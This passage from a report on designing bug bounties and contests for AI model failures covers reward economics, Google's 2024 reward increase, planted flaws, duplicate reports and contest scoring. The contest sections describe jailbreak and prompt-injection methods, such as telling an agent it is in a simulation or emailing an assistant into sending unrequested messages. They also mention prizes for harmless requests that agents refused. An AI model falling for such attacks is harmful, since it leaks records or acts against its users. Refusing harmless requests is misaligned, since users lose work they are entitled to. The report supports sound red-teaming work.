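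Individual payments are uneven too. Across the 24,091 HackerOne payments visible to Wachs, the mean was $1,047 and the median was $300. Five of the 24 hunters interviewed by Akgul and colleagues said the uncertainty kept them from hunting full time. Few hunters can therefore afford to give a developer a month of undivided attention without guaranteed pay.

### Secrecy, legal risk and vetting

Public programmes attract 3.5 times as many hunters as private ones on average, according to HackerOne figures that Sridhar and Ng cite. Wachs notes that nondisclosure agreements are common in private programmes and that companies rarely let hunters publish their findings. Hunters who can't publish lose a credential they could show to employers, and other hunters lose a chance to learn from their work. Of the 24 people whom Akgul and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they learned from published reports.

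Limits on publication had a weight of 0.041 among the obstacles, so a secrecy agreement may deter fewer working bug hunters than slow replies do. Academics may mind it more because they need to publish.

Legal risk can stop people from taking part. Many programmes offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action against hunters who follow the rules. Six of the 24 interviewees would not consider a programme without one. Sridhar and Ng cite a HackerOne survey of 1,698 of its top hunters, in which nearly a quarter said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no disclosure policy and they feared liability. Someone who spends weeks asking a chatbot about pathogens might reasonably worry about losing an account or attracting the police, so a clear written promise probably matters at least as much for that work as for ordinary software.

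Vetting has become stricter since AI tools began to flood programmes with poor reports. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) lists some of the new rules. Cantina, a bounty platform, takes a deposit with each report and keeps it if the report is spam. Immunefi, another platform, limits newcomers to one report a day until they have earned a reward. The Node.js software project blocks newcomers with no track record from submitting.

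Oyama and colleagues built a mathematical model of how such rules affect participation, in which skilled hunters join only if their expected payoff covers the cost of taking part. When that cost rises and the bounty stays the same, hunters leave until the payoff for those who remain is high enough to cover it. In one set of calculations, the number of skilled hunters fell from about 26 to about nine. Each remaining hunter searched harder, but total effort fell. Attackers, who don't need the platform's permission, carried on as before.

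The drop from 26 to nine depends on assumed values, so a developer can't use it as a forecast. But a drop is still plausible for the AI bounties that require an application, relevant experience and a signed agreement. A developer that vets hunters this way should expect fewer of them, and may have to pay each one more to get the same amount of searching.

### Treating a model release as a new programme

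We can infer from these software figures that a new AI model resembles a new programme. Training changes how a model behaves, so it may create easy failures that nobody has reported yet, and publicity around its release may bring back hunters who had moved on. For software, Maillart and colleagues similarly suggest drawing hunters' attention to each major update, perhaps with a temporary increase in rewards, though they didn't test whether this works.

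Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each release brings back the full initial surge. Two six-month bounties, one for each release, would find twice as much as one. Running a single bounty on the same model for a full year would find only about 1.5 times as much as running it for six months. Restarting at the second release would therefore produce about 32% more findings over the year.

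That figure is optimistic for several reasons. Jailbreaks often carry over from one model to the next, so some of the early reports may describe ones that are already known. A minor update may leave little new to find. If each hunter has a limited stock of ideas, the same 20 invited people may have used most of theirs on the previous model. That is a reason to invite some new hunters each time. Other developers releasing models that week may also be competing for the same hunters.

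If the surge does return, a developer needs reviewers and reward money ready on the first day. For an illustrative total of 60 findings over six months, the t^0.6 formula predicts about 20 findings in the first month and six in the last. Hunters who use AI tools might make the early surge even more concentrated by trying in days what used to take weeks.

It makes sense to open or relaunch a bounty at each major release, and to concentrate most of the publicity and any bonus rewards around that time. The programme can stay open between releases, because late findings still matter and cost little in rewards if few arrive. The developer should also record how many people searched and for how long, including those who found nothing. If reports decline while the same number of people are still searching, the easy failures have probably run out, but a decline after searchers have left is much weaker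 evidence about the model.

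## Setting rewards so that severe failures are worth looking for

Suppose a hunter can spend each day looking for one of two kinds of flaw. A trivial flaw pays $250, and a day's search has a 50% chance of finding one. A severe flaw pays $25,000, but the daily chance is only 0.5%. Either search earns $125 a day on average. Over 100 days, a hunter who looks for trivial flaws will usually earn between $10,000 and $15,000, while one who looks for severe flaws has a 61% chance of earning nothing (0.995 to the power of 100).

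Competition makes the severe flaw even less attractive. If there is a 40% risk that someone else reports it first, average earnings fall to $75 a day and the chance of earning nothing in 100 days rises to 74%. Rivals can also report trivial flaws first, but the hunter then loses only about two days' work, compared with about 200 days for a severe flaw.

The developer could bring the average back to $125 a day by offering about $41,700 for the severe flaw. A hunter who depends on the income would probably want more, because most of the risk would remain. How much more is hard to work out from theory, but Google has tried a large increase and its researchers measured the effect.

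### Google's 2024 reward increase

Google's main bounty programme, which covers its websites and online services, had hardly changed its rewards since 2013. In July 2024 the company raised the maximum reward for bugs in top-tier systems, where a flaw could have global impact, from $31,337 to $101,010. It left rewards for the lowest tier roughly unchanged. Wang and colleagues, who had access to Google's private records, compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. Their data cover 957 bugs from 487 hunters.

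| Type of bug | Bugs per month, before and after | Average reward, before and after | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 35.4, then 48.3 | $1,507, then $4,175 | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Top tier | 0.33, then 3.33 | $7,417, then $16,626 | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit (first version of the paper) | 1.50, then 5.67 | $5,064, then $11,567 | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |

Wang and colleagues based the elasticities on the average reward Google actually paid. The elasticity for all bugs was about 0.2, at the top of the range Sridhar and Ng estimated for HackerOne. It was only slightly higher for bugs that reviewers rated high or critical severity, at 0.24 in the revised paper and 0.26 in the first version, which gave an interval of 0.08 to 0.65. Severity is how bad the attack is, while the tier is based on how sensitive the target is.

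Reports of top-tier bugs rose far more sharply. Google received about six in the 18 months before the reward increase and 20 in the six months after it.

High-merit bugs are those that reviewers marked as reports of exceptional quality. Their estimated elasticity fell from 2.16 to 1.34 when Wang and colleagues revised the paper, and the new interval includes values below 1. An elasticity above 1 means that findings grow by a larger percentage than the reward does. The evidence for this is good for top-tier bugs but only suggestive for high-merit ones.

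The elasticity of 7.24 is too uncertain to use as a forecast, even for top-tier bugs. It rests on six early bugs, and if there had been nine, it would have been about 4.6. It also depends on how one measures the increase in rewards. The average top-tier payment rose by 124%, but the advertised maximum rose by 222%, and using the maximum would give an elasticity of about 4. Hunters see the advertised maximum before they start and learn the actual payment only later, so it isn't obvious which they respond to.

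Some of the jump may also come from relabelling. Google's old reward table had a column for applications that permit taking over a Google account. The new table replaced it with one for "Tier 0" domains or global impact, so reviewers may have counted some bugs as top-tier that they would once have put lower. But relabelling is unlikely to explain the whole jump, because high-merit bugs also became much more common, and the high-merit label doesn't depend on the table's columns.

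### Whether the money caused the increase

For comparison, Wang and colleagues looked at two Google programmes whose posted rewards stayed the same, one covering abuse of Google's products and the other its open-source software. Together they received 367 bugs from 199 hunters over the two years. Their monthly total rose by 11%, compared with 37% in the main programme, and no type of bug showed a statistically significant change. If bug hunting had become more popular everywhere, these programmes should have benefited too.

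The comparison also shows that average payments are noisy. In the two programmes with unchanged rewards, the average payment per bug still rose by 76%, presumably because the mix of bugs changed. Better bugs could also have raised the average payment in the main programme, even without a new reward table. The elasticities are based on the whole rise in payments, so they may understate how strongly hunters responded to the change in rewards.

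Another test, a regression discontinuity, fits one trend line to the months before the July 2024 reward increase and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines at July. If nothing else changed at that moment, the gap is the effect of the higher rewards. For all bugs, the gap was 13 a month, but the interval ran from −2.5 to 28.6, so the true effect could have been zero. For top-tier bugs, the gap was about two a month and unlikely to be due to chance. High-merit bugs climbed over the following months rather than jumping in July, as one would expect if hunters began looking for hard bugs in July and took a while to find them.

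In October 2024 Google also moved its cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues counted both programmes together because they covered the same products as before, but the launch gave the rewards fresh publicity, which could itself have brought in more reports. When the researchers left out all cloud bugs, the increase in the total disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit bugs remained. The evidence is therefore reasonably strong that the money brought in more of the most valuable bugs, but weak that it brought in more bugs overall.

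The effect may have been larger than it looked, because Wang and colleagues excluded bugs from research grants and special events. Google ran a large event in October and offered a large grant in December, both for top hunters, which probably took some of the best people away from ordinary bounty work just when the higher rewards should have been attracting them.

The effect may not have lasted. The total kept growing in 2025, but top-tier and high-merit bugs seemed to taper off later that year. Wang and colleagues suggest that these bugs may have become harder to find after hunters had found so many in late 2024. If so, Google was partly paying to find a limited stock of bugs sooner. That is still useful, because an attacker might have found them first, but a developer shouldn't expect the rate of the first six months to continue. AI tools, new products and higher rewards at other companies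 also affected the 2025 figures, so it is hard to be sure.

### Who found the extra bugs

Hunters who first reported something after the increase contributed much of the rise in the total. The number of newcomers each month hardly changed, but a small group of these new hunters were unusually productive. Very few had come from Google's other programmes.

Hunters who had taken part before rewards increased found fewer bugs in total afterward, which is normal as people gradually stop participating. But they found more top-tier and high-merit bugs, so the higher rewards seem to have redirected their effort. Wang and colleagues think hunters may already have been finding nearly all the easy bugs they could, while still being able to shift more effort to valuable ones.

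We can infer that a private AI bounty would get only part of this benefit. A higher reward might persuade existing hunters to give up easier work, but it can't attract talented people who haven't heard of the programme or can't get in. A developer that raises a private reward should also publicise the amount and accept applications, or it may miss the kind of newcomers who produced much of the benefit at Google.

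### What one more finding costs

A developer that raises a reward pays the higher amount for every finding, including those it would have received anyway. The average cost of a finding is the reward, but the marginal cost, the cost of getting one more, can be much higher.

Let p be the reward and Q the number of findings at that reward, so that the developer pays pQ in total. A small increase in the reward, dp, brings in dQ more findings. The developer pays p for each of these, plus dp for each of the original Q. Dividing the extra cost by the number of extra findings gives a marginal cost of p + Q(dp/dQ). The elasticity, ε, is (dQ/Q) divided by (dp/p), so Q(dp/dQ) equals p/ε. Therefore:

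marginal cost = p(1 + 1/ε)

One more finding costs nearly six times the reward at Google's overall elasticity of about 0.2, about 1.75 times at 1.34 (the revised estimate for high-merit bugs), and about 1.14 times at 7.24.

Suppose a developer pays $10,000 each for ten jailbreaks a year and raises the reward to $11,000. If the elasticity is 0.2, it will get 10.2 jailbreaks a year on average, and its annual bill will rise from $100,000 to $112,200. It will spend an extra $12,200 a year to get one more jailbreak every five years, or $61,000 per extra jailbreak. If the elasticity is 1.34, it will get 11.34 jailbreaks a year for $124,740, and each extra one will cost about $18,500.

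We can do a similar calculation with Google's figures if we assume that the higher rewards caused the whole increase in bugs found. Google's average monthly spending on rewards rose from about $53,000 to about $202,000, and it got 13 more bugs a month, at about $11,500 for each extra bug. Before it raised rewards, it paid an average of $1,507 per bug. For top-tier bugs, monthly spending rose from about $2,500 to $55,000, and Google got three more a month, at about $17,600 each. An extra top-tier bug therefore cost only about 50% more than an extra bug of any kind, though it was presumably worth far more.

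The formula also implies that raising the reward is worthwhile as long as one more finding is worth more to the developer than its marginal cost. If a finding is worth V and the elasticity is ε, the best reward is Vε/(1 + ε). For a jailbreak worth an illustrative $60,000 to the developer, the best reward is $10,000 if the elasticity is 0.2 and about $34,400 if it is 1.34. A developer that offered the full $60,000 would pay too much in either case, because it would also pay the higher price for findings it could have had for less.

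This rule requires the value of a finding and the elasticity for model failures, and no AI developer has published either. It also leaves out the staff time needed to check reports. But it shows why raising all rewards is usually poor value. If the elasticity is low, most of the extra money goes to people who would have reported their findings anyway.

### Steeper tiers and bonuses for quality

A developer can avoid much of this waste by raising rewards only for the findings it most wants. Google did this in 2024. A hunter who can run code on a top-tier Google server may now earn $101,010, compared with $200 for a minor flaw on a low-priority site.

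The low elasticity for ordinary bugs suggests that a developer could cut the lowest rewards to raise the highest. Suppose a programme pays $500 each for 100 minor findings a year. If the elasticity is 0.2 throughout, halving the reward would lose about 13 findings and save about $28,000, enough to pay for one more severe finding at $25,000. However, all the Google evidence comes from a reward increase. Hunters might react more strongly to a cut, and newcomers who would have started with minor findings might never go on to find severe ones.

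Steep tiers also give hunters more reason to dispute how a developer rates a finding. If the next tier pays $25,000 more, a hunter may find it worthwhile to argue for weeks. Someone who finds a moderate flaw may also delay reporting it while trying to build it into a severe one, which leaves the flaw unfixed. These problems are likely to be worse for model failures because developers have no agreed scale of severity. One solution is to base the tiers on something anyone can count, such as how many questions from a fixed set a jailbreak gets the model to answer.

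Bonuses for quality, like those Google's reviewers apply, can change what a hunter does after finding a flaw. An AI developer might pay extra for evidence that a jailbreak works on many requests, or for a correct explanation of why it works. This work may take the hunter an afternoon, whereas the developer's staff would have to start from nothing.

### Sharing a prize

Suppose two hunters find the same flaw in the same week, the reward is $25,000, and who reports it first is a matter of luck. If the developer pays only the first, each hunter has an even chance of getting $25,000 or nothing. If they split the reward, each gets $12,500. The average reward per hunter and the developer's cost are the same either way, but hunters who dislike risk will prefer the split.

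Sharing rewards gives up some advantages of paying only the first reporter, though. Hunters have less reason to hurry, and one who brings in a friend can claim two shares. A developer could keep most of the incentive to report quickly by limiting sharing to reports that arrive within a few days of each other. It would also need to know who its hunters are. That is easier in a private programme, so sharing may suit the vetted bounties for dangerous jailbreaks better than public ones.

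### Research grants

A research grant pays someone to look for flaws even if they find nothing, so it can protect a hunter who would otherwise face a 61% chance of earning nothing. Instead of paying $25,000 for each severe flaw, the developer could pay $5,000 in advance for 100 days' work and $15,000 for each severe flaw. The hunter would still earn $12,500 on average, but never less than $5,000.

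With a grant, the developer takes on some of the risk and has to trust the hunter to do the work. Grants therefore make the most sense for people with a record of good findings, and Google often aims its own at top hunters. Google's study doesn't show whether grants produce more findings per dollar than bounties, because Wang and colleagues excluded bugs found through grants. They do report that the December 2024 grant drew top hunters away from their usual bounty work, so a grant can at least change how skilled people spend their time.

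### Planting a flaw for hunters to find

A hunter may also hesitate because there might be nothing to find, so a developer could deliberately put a flaw into the system and offer a reward for finding it. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) proposes this idea and uses a mathematical model to work out when it would help.

In the model, each hunter has a private cost of searching and takes part if the expected winnings exceed that cost. If several hunters find the same flaw, one of them, chosen at random, gets the reward. A reward for a real flaw is a fairly weak incentive, because the flaw may not exist, and a hunter may miss it if it does. A reward for an easy-to-find flaw that the developer planted is a stronger incentive for the same money. One planted flaw is enough, since the developer does best by putting all the money for planted flaws on the easiest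 one.

Gersbach and colleagues give an example with two hunters, restated here with each unit as $100,000. There is a 50% chance that a real flaw exists. If it does, each hunter who searches has a 50% chance of finding it, and the discovery is worth $200,000 to the developer. Each hunter's cost of searching is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000. The developer can promise at most $50,000 in rewards.

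| | All $50,000 for the real flaw | About $34,000 for the real flaw and $16,000 for a planted one |
|---|---|---|
| A hunter takes part if searching costs less than | $12,100 | $22,200 |
| Chance that someone finds the real flaw, if it exists | 12% | 21% |
| Developer's average gain after paying rewards | $8,800 | $11,100 |

The planted flaw helps here only because the developer can't promise more than $50,000. If it could promise about $94,000 for the real flaw alone, just as many hunters would take part, and its average payout would still be about $9,900 because it would rarely have to pay the larger reward. A company with plenty of money can therefore offer more for the real flaw instead of planting one. Gersbach and colleagues find that planting is most useful when the budget is small, a real flaw is likely to exist, or finding one is very valuable.

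The model also assumes, generously, that one fixed cost covers a hunter's search for both flaws. In practice, someone might find the easy planted flaw in an hour, collect the reward and stop, so the developer would have paid for very little searching. A harder planted flaw, or one that hunters could reach only by testing the part of the system that worries the developer most, would reduce this problem, but the model doesn't specify how hard the flaw should be.

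For an AI model, the planted failure could be a harmless secret, such as a made-up recipe, that the developer tells the model to withhold. The developer would put the secret in a copy of the model that only hunters can use and protect it with a slightly weakened version of the real safeguards. Nobody seems to have tried this in an AI bounty, and the evidence for planted flaws in ordinary software is theoretical.

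Hunters would need proof that the planted flaw existed. Otherwise a developer could advertise one that didn't exist, or call a real flaw planted and pay the lower reward. Gersbach and colleagues suggest a commitment scheme, in which the developer publishes a coded fingerprint of the planted flaw before the search starts. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw, but once the developer discloses the flaw at the end, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint. Alternatively, a trusted third party could hold the keys to an encrypted description, or a notary could sign a statement. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a flaw exists without showing where, would convince hunters from the start, but it is still difficult to produce for practical software.

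A planted flaw has other uses. Anyone who finds it has shown that they searched, so the developer can read their other reports first. The number of people who find it gives a rough idea of how many are searching. A new planted flaw might bring hunters back to an old programme.

### What a contest rewards when it counts breaks

Contests have tried more varied rewards than bounties have. In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited people to make AI agents break their own rules. In one scenario, entrants had to get an agent working as a medical clerk to reveal another patient's records. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios and produced more than 62,000 successful attacks, or "breaks".

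The contest rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided the $171,800 prize pool as follows:

| What earned the money | Amount |
|---|---|
| A high place in the rankings by number of breaks | $86,000 |
| Each break, as an equal share of a fixed pool | $45,000 |
| Being first to break a model in all of a week's new scenarios ($300 each time) | $25,800 |
| Finding harmless requests that the agents refused | $10,000 |
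| Being one of the first 50 newcomers to score a break | $5,000 |

About three-quarters of the money therefore depended on the number of breaks. An entrant could count one break per combination of model and scenario, and faster entrants won ties.

Speed mattered a great deal. Gray Swan (2025) reported that the top five entrants each finished with 924 breaks, probably because they had broken nearly everything on offer. The fastest of them got $2,000 for first place and the slowest got $1,000 for fifth. The difference was larger when all prizes were included, with the fourth-place entrant winning $9,262 and the fifth-place entrant $3,659. A developer learns little from knowing which of five people broke the same things first, although the race may have made all five work faster.

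The prize pool came to less than $3 per break, but a break was not necessarily a new finding. Some attacks were templates that an entrant could reuse by changing only the harmful request. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes one that worked in 58%, 50% and 45% of scenarios on three of Google's Gemini models, and in 33% on each of two other models. If those percentages apply to all 44 scenarios, this template would count as about 96 breaks.

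*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the same thing from a later Gray Swan contest with a $40,000 prize pool, in which 464 people made 8,648 successful attacks on 13 models. The organisers removed exact copies of an attack on the same model and scenario, but changing one word got an attack past this check. One template, which told the agent it was inside a simulation, accounted for 63 nearly identical successes across 21 scenarios and nine models.

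Dziemian and colleagues looked for such templates with software that turns each attack into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and then grouped the closest matches. They found five groups that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups each came entirely from one person. The groups contained only 117 attacks, so near-copies may not have been a large part of the contest. But this method would miss two attacks that used the same trick in quite different words.

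Counting breaks also gives the same credit for an easy target as for a hard one. In the 2025 contest, successful attacks as a share of all chats ranged from 1.47% on the most resistant model to 6.49% on the least resistant. Developers learn more from breaks of resistant models. In the later contest, 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An entrant paid per break has no reason to prefer the harder model until the easier ones run out.

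The 2025 organisers had good reasons to count breaks. They wanted to compare 22 models and build a large set of test attacks, so it was useful to know that one template works in 25 scenarios. The rule was also simple enough for software to apply 62,000 times, with people needed only for appeals. But a developer that already knows about the template and wants to find new failures would be paying for more examples of one it knows.

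### Paying more for what is rare or new

Microsoft used a different rule in LLMail-Inject, a contest that ran from December 2024 to February 2025. Entrants wrote emails to trick an AI assistant into sending a message its user hadn't asked for. There were 40 levels, each with its own combination of scenario, model and defence. Under the contest rules, the first team to solve a level started with 40,000 points, and each later team started with 5% less than the one before, down to a minimum of 30,000. Every team's points for that level were then multiplied by 0.85 for each team that had solved it.

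A team got 34,000 points if it was the only one to solve a level, but about 7,900 if it was the first of ten. Solving a level early was worth at most a third more than solving it late, while solving one that few others solved was worth several times more than solving one that many did. This comes close to rewarding difficulty, and the organisers didn't have to guess beforehand which levels would be difficult. The disadvantage is that nobody knows what a solution is worth until the contest ends, since every later solver reduces its value.

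Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) reports that 224 teams made 370,724 submissions for a prize pool of only $10,000. The top two teams each solved 36 levels and the next two solved 35. Microsoft didn't also run the contest with a simple count, so the results can't show whether the scoring rule produced better attacks.

The rule rewards rare solutions, but a team can still use one trick on several difficult levels. In a follow-up contest with $6,000 in prizes, Microsoft blocked the attacks that had succeeded the first time, along with paraphrases of them, so entrants had to find new attacks to score. An AI developer could do the same between rounds of a bounty, although it would first have to build a filter that recognises paraphrases of old attacks.

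Gray Swan has also tried alternatives. In a later contest, an attack counted only if it worked in every one of several test cases, and about 7% of submissions passed. Gray Swan's *DEF CON 33 Prizes* offered four $250 awards for quality and creativity, including one for the most elegant exploit. Judges can recognise a new idea that a formula would miss, but they could hardly have read all 62,000 breaks.

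A developer could combine these approaches by paying a large reward for a new technique and a small one for each further scenario in which it works. Suppose the rewards are $2,000 and $50. The simulation template, which worked in 21 scenarios, would earn $3,000, and a trick that worked in only one would earn $2,000. If the developer instead paid a flat $500 per scenario, the template would earn $10,500 and the other trick $500. The combined rule still pays the hunter to find out how widely a technique works, but pasting the same text into new scenarios earns little. Someone has to decide what counts as a new technique, and software that groups similar attacks can only help with the obvious cases.

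Whatever the rule, it is best to settle it before anyone starts. The African Trust & Safety LLM Challenge, a $5,000 contest on the Zindi platform, opened on 20 March 2026. Four days later, meganomaly (2026) announced on Zindi's behalf, in *Scoring Update*, that the organisers had changed the scoring so that repeated attacks would no longer raise an entrant's score, and had rescored earlier submissions. Entrants complained, and one pointed out a more basic weakness. Entrants sent in the model's supposed answers along with their prompts, and an invented answer that this person had submitted as a test was accepted.

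## Handling duplicate and invalid reports

A developer will have to check many reports that earn nothing, however it sets its rewards. Some are duplicates, because several people search the same product. Others are invalid, mostly because hunters send in suspected flaws without checking them. Both waste the developer's time, but a duplicate also means a competent hunter has worked for nothing.

### Why duplicates grow with the crowd

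Suppose a product has one flaw, and each hunter has a 20% chance of finding it, independently of the others. With n hunters, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.8^n, and the average number of reports is 0.2n. All reports after the first are duplicates.

| Hunters | Chance that someone finds the flaw | Average number of reports | Share of reports that are duplicates | Each hunter's chance of getting the bounty |
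|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.2 | 0% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 1 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 89% | 2 | 55% | 9% |
| 20 | 99% | 4 | 75% | 5% |

Going from 10 hunters to 20 doubles the number of reports to check but raises the chance of finding the flaw by only about 10 percentage points. The developer still pays at most one bounty, so the hunters' repeated searching goes unpaid. A hunter who has a 20% chance of earning the bounty when searching alone has only a 9% chance when 10 hunters are searching. The developer would have to offer about 2.2 times as much to restore that hunter's average earnings. Otherwise, hunters who expect many competitors have good reason to search elsewhere.

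Hard flaws produce far fewer duplicates. If each of the ten hunters has a 1% chance of finding the flaw, about 4% of reports are duplicates. Most duplicates are therefore reports of easy flaws, so they also give some information about what remains to be found.

The table assumes that hunters search independently, which is less realistic when many of them use the same AI tools. In the extreme case, ten hunters run one tool that finds the flaw either for all of them or for none. If it succeeds 20% of the time, the developer still gets two reports on average, but the chance of finding the flaw is only 20%, and 90% of the reports are duplicates. Something like this has happened to curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* says that curl can receive reports of the same flaw several days in a row, and that the maintainer of HAProxy, which spreads web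 traffic across servers, has noticed this too.

A developer can reduce the overlap by spreading hunters out. Suppose it has five products, each with one flaw like the one in the table. If all ten hunters search the same product, they find 0.89 flaws on average. If two search each product, they find 1.8 flaws on average, and only 10% of their reports are duplicates. For an AI model, the developer could ask some hunters to work on agents and others on requests in less common languages.

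Some overlap is still useful because people notice different things. Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags (2016), in *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms*, cite an experiment in which 30 people reviewed the code of a small web application with seven flaws. Nobody found all seven alone, but a random half of the group had about a 95% chance of finding them all collectively.

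### When extra hunters cost more than they save

A larger crowd can also make a bounty worse value by finding too much. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* (Zhou and Hui, 2026) mathematically models a company and outside hackers racing to find a single flaw. Each participant's chance of finding it first is their effort divided by everyone's total effort plus a number representing the flaw's difficulty. Some hackers would attack the company if it had no bounty but will report the flaw for a large enough reward, some always attack, and others search only because there is a bounty.

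In an invented example, the company's effort is 4, the attackers' is 2, and the difficulty is 4, so attackers find the flaw first 20% of the time. An attack costs the company $100,000, so the average loss is $20,000. A $20,000 bounty then leads half of the attackers to report the flaw instead. The average loss from attacks falls to $10,000 and the average bounty payment is $2,000, for a total of $12,000.

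Suppose the bounty also attracts new hunters with a combined effort of 10. The chance of an attack halves to 5%, but people who report the flaw now find it first 55% of the time. On average, the company loses $5,000 to attacks and pays $11,000 in bounties, so its total cost rises to $16,000. It often pays for a flaw that its own staff would have found or that nobody would have exploited.

This example holds everyone's effort fixed, whereas Zhou and Hui let the company and the hackers adjust. They find that extra hunters always improve security, even when the company pays more overall. How much that improvement is worth depends heavily on the potential harm. If an attack cost $1 million instead of $100,000, the new hunters would cut the company's total cost from $102,000 to $61,000. A developer worried about help with biological weapons therefore has much more reason to want a crowd than one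 worried about rude replies.

### Why hunters send in unchecked reports

Many of the reports that bug bounty platforms received in their early years were duplicates or invalid. Bugcrowd counted about 37,000 reports to 166 programmes between the start of 2013 and mid-2015. In public programmes, roughly 40% were duplicates, 35% were invalid, and only 18% were useful, according to SecurityWeek's *Invitation-Only Bug Bounty Programs Becoming More Popular*. At HackerOne, 54% of reports were invalid before it began trying to reduce them in 2015. These figures are over ten years old, and the platforms may not have defined "invalid" in the same way.

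Bugcrowd's most prolific hunter had sent in more than 1,000 reports. Companies accepted 4% of them and paid an average of $20 for each valid one, so the hunter had earned roughly $800. If we assume for illustration that each report cost $150 to check, the companies would have spent about $150,000 checking them.

Laszka and colleagues explain this behaviour with a simple model of a hunter's time. Suppose a hunter has 20 suspected flaws, of which four are real, and each real one earns $500. The hunter earns $2,000 whether they send in all 20 or first spend two days weeding out the 16 false ones. The company would much rather read four reports than 20, but it pays nothing extra for the checking. Without a penalty for invalid reports, a hunter who wants to earn as much as possible therefore does no checking.

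A careful report can still be invalid because companies disagree about what counts as a flaw. GitHub says users are generally responsible for prompt injection hidden in untrusted material they choose to give an AI tool. OpenAI's safety bounty pays for some attacks of this kind, so one company could reject an accurate report that the other would accept.

### The break-even rate

A developer can work out how many bad reports it can afford to read. Let q be the share of reports that are both valid and new, c the cost of checking one report, V the value of a finding to the developer, and b the bounty. The developer spends c on every report and gains V − b on a fraction q of them, so its average gain per report is q(V − b) − c. This is zero when:

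q = c/(V − b)

Suppose c, the cost of reviewing a report, is $150. If a useful finding is worth $10,000 more than its bounty, the developer breaks even when 1.5% of reports are useful, or about 66 useless reports for each useful one. If the difference is only $500, it breaks even at 30%, or just over two useless reports for each useful one. At Bugcrowd's 18% rate in public programmes, reviewing reports would have been worthwhile only if each useful finding was worth at least $833 more than its bounty.

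A higher bounty raises the break-even rate, because the developer keeps less of the value of each finding. Laszka and colleagues give an example in which a finding is worth ten times the cost of checking a report, and a fifth of suspected flaws are real. If a check costs $150, a finding is worth $1,500, and the company does best with a bounty of about $310. A $750 bounty raises the break-even rate to 20%, the same as the share of valid reports, so the company gains nothing.

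The rule uses averages, but a developer can treat minor and severe flaws differently. If reports of minor flaws fall below the break-even rate, it can stop accepting them and keep reading reports of severe ones. The rule also assumes that the developer can always hire more people to check reports. If it can't, bad reports delay good ones, and the bounty hunters Akgul and colleagues surveyed already considered slow replies the worst obstacle in their work.

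### The flood of AI-written reports

AI tools made plausible reports much easier to write, and curl was one of the first projects to stop paying for reports, ending its bounty on 31 January 2026. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, explained the decision on his blog, daniel.haxx.se. The bounty had paid over $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities since April 2019. More than 15% of reports used to be confirmed vulnerabilities, but in 2025 the rate fell below 5%. If each report cost $150 to check, a drop from 15% to 5% would raise the checking cost per confirmed vulnerability from $1,000 to $3,000, and a finding would have to be worth at least that much more than its bounty. A separate fund, the Internet Bug Bounty, had been paying the rewards, so the main burden on curl was the time its maintainers spent on reports.

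The number of reports fell sharply at first. In March curl went back to taking reports through HackerOne, still without rewards, and they soon became much better and more numerous than ever. daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) put the volume in April at about double the 2025 rate, with 15% to 16% of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities. Curl was therefore confirming roughly six times as many vulnerabilities a month as in 2025. Almost all the reports involved AI. By May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his working days on them.

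The money probably attracted some of curl's junk reports, but it can't be the whole explanation. AI tools improved over the same months that the junk disappeared, and maintainers of many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same change, including those of Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, has long paid bounties. According to HackerOne's figures, other open-source programmes that paid bounties, such as Ruby and Rails, also hadn't had curl's surge of reports in 2025. Curl's experience doesn't show that people would report severe flaws for free, since all the vulnerabilities found there in the last few years were of low or medium severity.

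Other programmes were still getting mostly false reports in 2026. Bugcrowd told the Financial Times that the number of reports it received more than quadrupled over three weeks in March and that most proved false, according to National Technology News' *Bug bounty programmes strained by ‘never ending’ AI reports*.

GitHub (2026) responded in July by splitting its bounty in two. It cut the public rewards and created a permanent invitation-only programme with much higher ones:

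| Severity | Public programme | Invitation-only programme |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

GitHub's public programme previously paid $20,000 to $30,000 or more for critical flaws, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). A hunter can qualify for the higher rewards with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. GitHub also limits hunters without a good enough record on HackerOne to four initial reports.

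GitHub's new rewards may discourage newcomers like those who found many flaws at Google after it raised rewards in 2024. GitHub now offers a newcomer at most half as much as before for a first critical flaw, although that flaw also gets them into the better-paid programme.

Apple instead capped the number of reports after unvalidated AI findings flooded its review queue, Ticong (2026) wrote in August in *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*. Apple confirmed the cap and a 30-day cool-off period to the Financial Times, though hunters can ask for a higher quota. The limits had been in place since June, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple caps security bug reports amid surge in AI-generated findings*.

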